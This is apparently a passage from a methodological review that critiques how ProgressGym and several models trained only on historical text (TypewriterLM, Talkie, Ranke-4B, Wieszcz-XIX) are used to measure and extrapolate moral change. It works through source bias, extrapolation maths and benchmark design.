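Qiu and colleagues also tracked five themes in the text itself: religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress and avoidance of uncertainty. GPT-4 scored a random sample of passages from 0 to 1 on each theme. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these scores from the passages' embeddings and applied it to the whole corpus.

The average score for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. Qiu and colleagues link the peak to the Reformation, and the fall to the Enlightenment, scientific discoveries and eighteenth-century political revolutions. PKU-Alignment's slides present the trends as evidence that the texts reflect changing values.

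Both turning points also follow changes in the sources. Early English Books Online begins in 1473, shortly before the peak. The Pile of Law and the Internet Archive, which together supply nearly 80% of the corpus, begin in 1710 and 1770, in the same century that the fall starts. Adding so much legal text could have lowered the average for religion even if no kind of writing became less religious, much as scientific text could have made "duty" rarer in Google Books.

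Religious writing probably did decline after 1700, but Qiu and colleagues do not test how much of the measured fall this explains. They could recalculate the trend using only Project Gutenberg, which has texts from every century, although its mix of books may have changed too. They could also compare sources within the same decades. The arrival of legal text would be a good explanation for the fall if legal documents from the 1790s scored much lower for religion than other texts from that decade, and a poor one if the scores were similar.

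The scores vary in quality. The researchers report R², which measures how much better the model's predictions are than always guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than that guess. For religion, R² was about 0.8 in each century from the fourteenth to the eighteenth (0.86 in the fifteenth), but −0.05 in the nineteenth, 0.57 in the twentieth and −0.20 in the twenty-first. The scoring was therefore least reliable in the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, both after the fall.

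The fall could still be real despite the negative R². If nearly all nineteenth-century passages scored close to zero for religion, there would be little variation to predict, and even small errors would make R² negative. But a consistent error in one century's scores would also make R² negative, and it would distort the trend. Comparing GPT-4's and the model's average scores for each century would show which had happened.

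### Modernised text and modern models

To clean the corpus, the researchers discarded texts without a usable date and removed passages that consisted mainly of symbols or meaningless characters, which cut the average document by about 15%. They then split the rest into short pieces and gave each to Mistral-7B, a small language model, with instructions to correct OCR errors, remove modern editors' additions and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English.

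Qiu and colleagues gave Mistral confusing instructions about when to rewrite a passage. At the start, they told it to rewrite a passage if its problems were "extremely rampant" and otherwise to reply with a code meaning "skip". At the end, they told it to reply with the code if cleaning "isn't absolutely unnecessary", which literally means whenever a passage might need some cleaning. They do not explain whether they kept skipped passages unchanged or discarded them. If they discarded them, this step could have changed the mix of texts as well as the wording.

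Rewriting can change a text's moral meaning. If Mistral turned "churl" into "peasant", for example, the writer's contempt would disappear. One passage from 1491, on how to help the dying, now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". "Lucky" is probably a mistake for an old spelling of "likely", in which case the advice was originally about anyone likely to die. The older a text is, the more of it Mistral would have had to rewrite, so the amount of modern wording probably varies by century.

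The cleaning was also incomplete. In the public dataset, the first ten documents still begin with credits for the people who prepared the electronic editions, and two are still in Finnish.

Like BERT, Llama 3 could carry modern values into the models of past centuries. When the researchers asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model's answer was that God is the ultimate ruler over all creation, but that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be God's appointee. The second part sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. The twenty-first-century model's answer was that the relationship depends on culture and religion. The two answers differ somewhat by period, but both sound like a present-day assistant.

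Qiu and colleagues compared the values of all nine century models. The worldviews of models from distant centuries generally differed more than those of models from neighbouring centuries, as one would expect if the historical text had affected them. All the models were very similar on the moral foundations. The researchers suggest that some basic moral values have been stable throughout history. This may be true, but the models would also be similar if training on historical text had barely changed Llama's original answers.

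Values left over from Llama would tend to make the measured change too small, while changing sources could make it too large. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The earliest models may keep the most modern values, because only Project Gutenberg supplies text for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and most of its text may date from later centuries. The thirteenth century could then look more modern than the sixteenth.

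The researchers later trained a second set of century models to capture historical values better, and compared them with an unmodified Llama 3. In the final version of the paper, they still acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

### The mathematics of extrapolation

To forecast a later century, ProgressGym's extrapolative algorithms draw a polynomial curve through the most recent values and extend it. It takes M + 1 points to determine a polynomial of degree M, so a straight line (M = 1) uses the last two centuries and a quadratic curve (M = 2) uses the last three. Let x(j) be the value in century j. Qiu and colleagues prove a theorem that implies the following forecast for K centuries after century n:

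forecast for n + K = Σ_j x(j) · Π_{k≠j} (n + K − k) / (j − k)

Here j and k run over the last M + 1 centuries, and Π means that the fractions are multiplied together. For a straight line extended by one century, the multiplier for x(n) is 2/1 = 2 and the multiplier for x(n−1) is 1/(−1) = −1. The rule is therefore

2x(n) − x(n−1)

which repeats the last century's change once more. For a quadratic curve extended by two centuries, the multipliers are (3 × 4)/(1 × 2) = 6, (2 × 4)/(−1 × 1) = −8 and (2 × 3)/(−2 × −1) = 3, so the rule is

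6x(n) − 8x(n−1) + 3x(n−2)

These are the first-order and second-order forecasts in the results table. The next table shows them for the earlier example of two groups with fixed views, where measured approval fell from 0.77 to 0.68 to 0.50 only because one group's share of the text grew.

| Rule | Forecast | True approval in the population | Random error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1 |
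| Straight line, one step ahead | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic curve, two steps ahead | −0.13 | 0.26 | 10.4 |

Both curves predict further moral change, though nobody has changed their mind. The quadratic forecast falls outside the 0-to-1 scale, which is impossible. The straight-line forecast is close to the population's true approval only by luck. Extending the line one more step gives 0.14, which is lower than the approval of either group.

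The last column shows how much each rule amplifies measurement errors. If the errors in different centuries are independent and equally large, the forecast's error is the error in a single century multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared multipliers. This factor is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.2 for the straight line and √(36 + 64 + 9) ≈ 10.4 for the quadratic curve.

An error in a single century can therefore distort a forecast considerably. Suppose approval is really 0.50 in three successive centuries, but a change of sources lowers the measurement in the middle one to 0.45. For the next century, the straight line predicts 0.55 and the quadratic curve predicts 0.65. A constant bias is much less harmful, because the multipliers in each rule add up to 1. If every measurement is 0.1 too high, the forecast is also 0.1 too high, but the bias creates no false trend.

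ProgressGym applies these rules to individual questions, not to average approval. Each question has two possible answers, and the researchers record +1 or −1 depending on which one the century's model favours. The size of a forecast is supposed to show how strong the future preference will be. In the table below, "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1.

| Answers in the last three centuries | Straight line, one step ahead | Quadratic curve, two steps ahead |
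|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, yes | 3 | 11 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | −5 |
| yes, no, yes | 3 | 17 |

ProgressGym represents a strong preference by repeating the question in the training data up to five times, so forecasts of 11 and 17 both become five copies of the question answered "yes".

The strangest result is in the third row, where a practice wins approval and keeps it for another century. The quadratic rule predicts strong disapproval two centuries later, because a quadratic curve that rises and levels off then turns down.

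The coding also exaggerates small differences. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, the code changes from +1 to −1, and the straight line predicts −3. A slight change in the mix of texts could cause such a fall.

These calculations use the theorem's definition of the forecast. The definition in Qiu and colleagues' main text would lower the degree of each curve by one. The second-order rule would then extend a straight line by two centuries, 3x(n) − 2x(n−1), which gives 0.14 in the two-group example and does not reverse a settled "yes". The theorem's definition fits better with their remark that an algorithm without a forecast is the zero-order case. Under either definition, the forecast extends a trend regardless of its cause.

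### An answer key from the same texts

ProgressGym's benchmark cannot expose this kind of error in forecasts. PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, a page of documentation for the code, describes how a test runs. At each step, the algorithm queries a program called the judge for the latest human preferences, updates its own model and then returns control to the judge for scoring. The judge uses the century models both to supply the preferences and to score the result, so if changing sources have biased those models, the scoring has the same bias.

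In the two-group example, suppose group A's share of the text falls again, from 50% to 20%. Measured approval becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, matching the straight-line forecast exactly. The benchmark would count this as a perfect forecast of moral change. An algorithm that predicted the population's true approval of 0.26 would score slightly worse.

For the same reason, a score of 8 out of 8 on PG-Follow would show only that an algorithm matched the century models. If the nineteenth-century model mostly reflected the views of judges and legislators, an algorithm could get full marks by reproducing those views.

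Detecting the bias requires evidence from outside the corpus. Opinion surveys could test at most the last step, because each step in ProgressGym covers a century. For earlier centuries, a researcher could train separate models on different sources from the same period. Large differences between the models' answers would show that the choice of source mattered, but agreement would not prove that either source represented the population.

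The benchmark can still be useful for testing whether an algorithm keeps up with changing values, since the century models need not be historically accurate for that. The failures with RLHF, for example, are a real finding about repeated retraining. But using the benchmark to compare forecasting rules is harder to defend, because the best rule depends on the shape of the trend. A straight line may forecast best if sources enter the corpus gradually, but not if real moral change comes in sudden bursts.

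ProgressGym also has only one human history to learn from, which it divides into nine points. With so few points, a rule can fit past changes well without being able to predict the next one. PKU-Alignment's slides list the difference between explaining and predicting as a key challenge for this approach.

### Proposed corrections and their limits

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They warn that the mix of sources and cultures in the corpus changes over time, which may bias the results. As remedies, they suggest more careful selection of texts, reweighting or other statistical methods. They also point out that getting an unbiased estimate from a biased sample requires a model of how the sample came about.

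Reweighting would help less here than it did with Victorian newspapers, because several sources are missing from whole centuries. The Pile of Law, for example, has no text from the sixteenth century. A researcher could hold the mix of all four sources constant only when comparing the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. To compare all nine, she would have to rely on Project Gutenberg, which averages about 350 documents per century. It would be better to find legal, religious and literary texts for every century and keep their shares constant. This would remove false trends caused by changing genres, but not those caused by changes in who wrote within each genre.

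ProgressGym also acknowledges that its corpus does not represent most human cultures. Adding texts in other languages would widen its coverage but could create new false trends if those texts were concentrated in certain centuries. If most of the added Chinese texts were from after 1900, for example, differences between Chinese and English writing would look like changes during the twentieth century.

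The last limitation Qiu and colleagues list would remain even with a perfect corpus. Extrapolation can strengthen or reverse an existing preference, but it cannot produce a new moral idea. ProgressGym uses the same questions and possible answers for every century, so its forecasts cannot include an answer missing from the questionnaire. Qiu and colleagues think new concepts have been a major force in moral progress, and suggest using AI systems for moral philosophy alongside historical data.

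PKU-Alignment's slides call the historical approach "more objective" than this philosophical one, and it relies less on anyone's explicit moral arguments. But the forecast also depends on which sources are used, how they are weighted and which curve is extended, and the historical record alone does not settle these choices.

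## Language models trained only on old text

ProgressGym's century models began as copies of Llama 3, so it is hard to tell how much of their answers comes from the past. Other researchers avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on old text alone. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that psychologists could use such models in place of experimental participants from populations that no longer exist. *Chronologic* cites these behavioural scientists' hope of reproducing a "collective mentality".

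Varnum conceded in an interview with Scientific American that bias would be a real challenge. He suggested weighting a model's survey answers to allow for it and comparing the results with other historical records that might reflect more of the population.

Weighting a language model's answers is difficult because the model has no individual respondents, whereas a pollster can give extra weight to the few labourers in a survey. A researcher can ask the model to answer as a farm labourer, but if labourers published almost nothing, the answer will come mainly from what clergymen, landowners and novelists wrote about them. Giving that answer more weight increases those writers' influence rather than the labourers'. Comparing the model's answers with other records, such as court testimony, is more promising, though a historian may not need the model where those records are good.

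### Four models and their sources

The table compares four projects. A token is a word or part of a word, and each project divides words slightly differently.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, 1913 to 1946 |
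| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 349 million in the largest version | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model whose training text comes almost entirely from Institutional Books, the collection of scans from Harvard Library. Poor people probably come closest to speaking for themselves in the transcripts of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which make up 0.07% of the corpus. Parliamentary debates make up five times as much. The researchers acknowledge that the corpus centres on the United States and Britain, and that they did not systematically study how the balance of sources affects the model. They claim only that it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

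Talkie, released in April 2026, learned from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the cut-off, so the model also learned from much older text. The variety of genres widens the range of subjects but may not widen the range of authors much, because judges, scientists and inventors were not representative of the population.

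Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B. *History LLMs*, a report by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth on a workshop they organised, includes a warning from another researcher, Ahmad. He argues that such models inherit inequalities in which archives survived, what institutions digitised and which languages dominate.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who supplied its text, about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The Jagiellonian Digital Library supplied 78.6% of it, so anything that library did not collect or scan is scarce in the corpus. The Polish National Library has the best newspapers of the period, but they are missing because Kocur could not download their text at the time. Three empires ruled Poland in this period, and 62.0% of the scanned documents appeared in Austria-Hungary, 22.8% in the Russian Empire and only 6.1%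 in the German Empire.

Kocur's figures on spelling show how a few publications can produce a trend. Nineteenth-century printers used both the older word ending *-cya* and the modern *-cja*, and most periodicals kept largely to one of them. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the modern form 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98%. Kocur plotted the modern form's share by decade for Warsaw, Kraków and Lwów, and at a typical point a single title supplied nearly half of the words counted. The curves therefore depend on which titles dominate each decade. If editors were as consistent in their moral opinions as in their spelling, changes in the mix of titles could also produce a moral trend in this corpus.

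### Copyright and the weight of later decades

Many of these models stop by 1930 largely because of copyright. American copyright in books of that period lasts up to 95 years, so books from 1930 became free to copy only in January 2026. According to *Chronologic*, copyright law and publishers' habits make the century before 1931 the richest source of training text, especially in English. Ranke-4B's later cut-offs show that the limit is not absolute.

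Researchers studying moral change can't check a model whose training text ends in 1930 against opinion surveys from the same period, because Gallup's polls didn't begin until 1935.

Within the permitted period, publishers issued more books as time went on, so later decades usually supply more of the text. Suppose that approval of some practice averaged 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the four quarters of the century from 1831 to 1930, and that the amount of text doubled from each quarter to the next. The quarters then supply 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 of the text, and average approval across the corpus is

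(1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2) / 15 ≈ 0.35

If approval fell steadily, it was at this level in about 1900. This is well below the century's simple average of 0.50 but well above the level in 1930. A model that answered with the average of its text would therefore represent neither the century as a whole nor the year it is named after.

Naming a year in the question helps only partly. *Chronologic* reports that when the conversational version of Talkie was asked to answer in the style of particular years, its text seemed about 13 years too late on average. The paper suggests that the larger supply of later books may be responsible.

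Comparing models with different cut-offs can also understate how much published opinion changed, because a model with a later cut-off usually learns from the earlier text too. Suppose approval averages 0.8 in text from before 1914 and 0.4 in text from 1914 to 1946, and the newer text makes up a quarter of the later model's training text. Average approval in the later model's training text is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The two models would differ by only 0.1 even though published opinion had moved by 0.4, and extrapolating from them would predict far too little change.

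### What a model's answer represents

A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text. If 90% of the passages about divorce in a corpus condemn it, an ideal model continuing a sentence about divorce would condemn it about 90% of the time. Because this is a percentage of passages rather than people, prolific authors have more influence on it and people who never published have none.

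A model trained only on old text can answer a question fluently even if nobody in the corpus had a view on it. When Kocur prompted the largest Wieszcz-XIX model about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it produced the date 1896 and a story about a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. The model could answer a moral question that no surviving author discussed just as fluently, and the mistake would be much harder to spot.

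Most people use these models only after instruction tuning, a further round of training that teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing text. This training can bring in modern judgements. TypewriterLM's makers tried hard to prevent that by restricting each answer to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". But a modern language model still ranked the possible answers for quality, and another wrote the first thousand questions, which people then reviewed. The rule also controls only vocabulary, and a writer can praise or condemn a practice in nearly the same words. *A Language Model from 1913* argues that more common methods, such as having a modern AI system grade a model's answers, inevitably introduce modern habits of language and behaviour.

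Instruction tuning can greatly change a model's performance. It raised Talkie's score from 2.9% to 34.5% on a test of knowledge about historical events before the model's cut-off. But when *Chronologic* measured which of several answers had the highest probability under the model, accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after tuning. A researcher therefore can't assume that the original and tuned versions would agree on a moral question.

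Wrong dates can also let later text into the training data. Institutional Books may record a long-running series under the year it began, so some volumes printed decades later passed TypewriterLM's 1913 filter. An early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. Such leaks seem rare, since TypewriterLM and Talkie each showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the later events tested. However, the researchers warn that modern values would be harder to detect than modern facts.

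Göttlich and colleagues write that models trained only on old text "encode the cultural, psychological, and normative patterns of past societies". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues are more cautious in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). They call such a model "a generative extension of what was written and preserved" and warn against treating it as a person sampled from a historical population.

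The disagreement is partly about which problem matters most. Göttlich and colleagues mainly want to remove hindsight, so that a model can reason about 1913 without knowing a world war is coming. A strict cut-off date for the training text largely achieves this. But it does not add the views of people who never wrote, so the phrase "past societies" is too broad.

### Tests of anachronism

Having a modern model imitate the past is cheaper than training one on old text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They estimated the date of each continuation from its style, using another program, and compared these estimates with those for real passages. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of dates was 0.310, where 0 would mean identical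 distributions. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help (0.350). The divergence was only 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained entirely on books from 1880 to 1914.

Further training of a modern model worked better. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on about 2,000 period passages, its divergence was 0.002. But when Underwood and colleagues showed experts four answers to the same question, one from a real period source and three from models, and asked them to pick the real one, the experts were right 56% of the time. They chose the answer from a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on period answers 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two unmodified models 14% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require training on period text from the start.

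*Chronologic* complicates that conclusion. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a context, such as a history published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. One form of the test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to three to seven wrong or anachronistic ones. Before instruction tuning, Talkie did better than a model of the same design trained on the modern web. On questions that called for a short passage, it ranked the authentic answer as most probable 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the modern model. Neither result is impressive, because random guessing would score between 12% and 25%.

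In the other form of the test, the model writes its own answer, and a language model judges it. In the harder cases, the judge compares the answer with both authentic and flawed ones. Scores in the table are out of 100, but on most writing tasks an average authentic answer scores only 90.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
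| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Recent commercial models are therefore much better at writing suitable answers, even though their training data covers later events. Their answers still tend towards caricature, with too much "thee" and "thou" and exaggeratedly pious women. A researcher who used these answers to measure moral change would probably overestimate it, because they exaggerate the difference between past and present.

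The researchers suggest studying manners with a model's probabilities instead of its written answers. One could take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability the model assigns to it for different dates, countries and kinds of writing. They do not think any model they tested is good enough for this yet.

None of these tests can show whether a model leaves people out, because the correct answers come from surviving texts. The *Chronologic* researchers began with a random selection from Institutional Books, the same collection that supplies nearly all of TypewriterLM's text. They then searched for neglected perspectives and added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in cities such as Bombay and Dublin. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model distinguishes an Indian nationalist's view of colonial education from a British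 official's, because both views reached print, but it can't test for the view of an Indian farmer who left no writing.

A model that answered like randomly chosen adults of 1850 might even score lower than one that imitated the writers of that time, because it would lose points wherever those adults disagreed with the writers. The researchers acknowledge that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to construct.

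### Moral questions put to the models

Yakura and colleagues came closer to measuring moral attitudes. They chose 12 questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on subjects such as contraception, capital punishment and married women's paid work. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence and had Talkie complete it 25 times with a one-word judgement, followed by a reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same sentences, and the two models gave opposite judgements on 10 of the 12.

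Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's usual verdict on the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll, and the two matched on five. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls are also later than the model's text, in one case by about forty years, so some disagreements could reflect real change in opinion. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against opinion from the period of its text.

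The wording of the sentences also mattered. Talkie treated "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as giving birth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately". The paper is also inconsistent about whether the version of Talkie they used was instruction-tuned, so it is unclear how far modern training might have influenced the verdicts.

Talkie's answer about interracial marriage was that it fails because racial difference prevents harmony. Many American states banned these marriages at the time, and the couples themselves can only have written a small part of the training text. The answer may fairly reflect what white authors published, but it is poor evidence of what everyone thought.

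Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to see how talking to Talkie affects people today. Earlier research had found that people tend to believe morality has declined, even though surveys over the decades show little change. The researchers recruited 240 people in Britain and the United States and assigned each to Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants talked to their model and tried to predict its answers to four of the moral questions. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

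The average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants assigned to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

The experiment shows that such a model can change beliefs about the past, but it does not show that the new beliefs are more accurate. Participants lowered their opinion of people in general after reading answers based on what a minority had published. They had also seen questions about contested subjects, and the two models gave conflicting answers on most of those subjects. Many participants went on to ask Talkie about race and women's rights. Its answers on those subjects may be weak evidence of how much people valued kindness or honesty.

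Kocur tested a Polish model for prejudice using openings that did not mention any group. Of 2,577 continuations from the largest model, 12.4% referred to a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests that roughly 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be a third of that or more than twice as high. Automated scoring would not give a reliable figure either. When five modern language models scored a similar set of continuations, the highest rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest.

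Kocur also gave the models an opening phrase about the "Jewish question" in Galicia. The middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model imitated a demographic analysis and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and 82,000 in the whole province within three lines. Many Polish Jews wrote in Yiddish or Hebrew, and a Polish-language corpus excludes those writings. The models therefore learned much more from what Polish newspapers printed about Jews than from what Jews wrote for each other.

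### Testing the effect of the sources

None of these experiments varied the mix of sources to see whether a model's moral answers changed. Underwood and colleagues suggest training models with and without the "New Woman" novels from around 1900, then comparing the results to find out whether those novels changed attitudes to marriage. The same design could measure how much a model's moral answers depend on whose writing it was trained on.

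For example, a researcher could train one set of models on 25% newspapers and 75% books, and another set on the reverse. Both sets would need the same amount of text from each decade, so that only the mix of sources differed. Each set should contain several models, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Kocur trained each model only once and so could not measure this variation. Small models would be affordable, since Kocur's largest cost about $67 to train. They write poorly, but a researcher could still measure the probability they assign to "right" and "wrong" as endings to the same sentence.

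If p₁ and p₂ are the average approval in the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are the newspapers' shares of the text, the effect of the sources is

(p₁ − p₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Suppose a model's approval score is 0.56 when newspapers make up 75% of its training text and 0.50 when they make up 25%. Dividing the difference in approval (0.06) by the difference in newspaper share (0.50) gives an effect of 0.12. If newspapers grew from 10% to 60% of a corpus over a century, they would create a false rise in approval of about 0.06, assuming the effect is proportional to their share. A researcher could then judge whether a measured trend was too large for the growth in newspapers to explain.

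Such an experiment could measure only differences between groups who published. To learn about other people, a researcher needs evidence from outside the texts, such as opinion polls, which began about a decade before Ranke-4B's latest cut-off in 1946. She could ask the 1946 model questions from polls of the late 1930s and early 1940s and compare its answers with the public's. A mismatch could come from who wrote the text, the weight of older text or instruction tuning. To separate these causes, she would need versions of the model that differed in only one of them.
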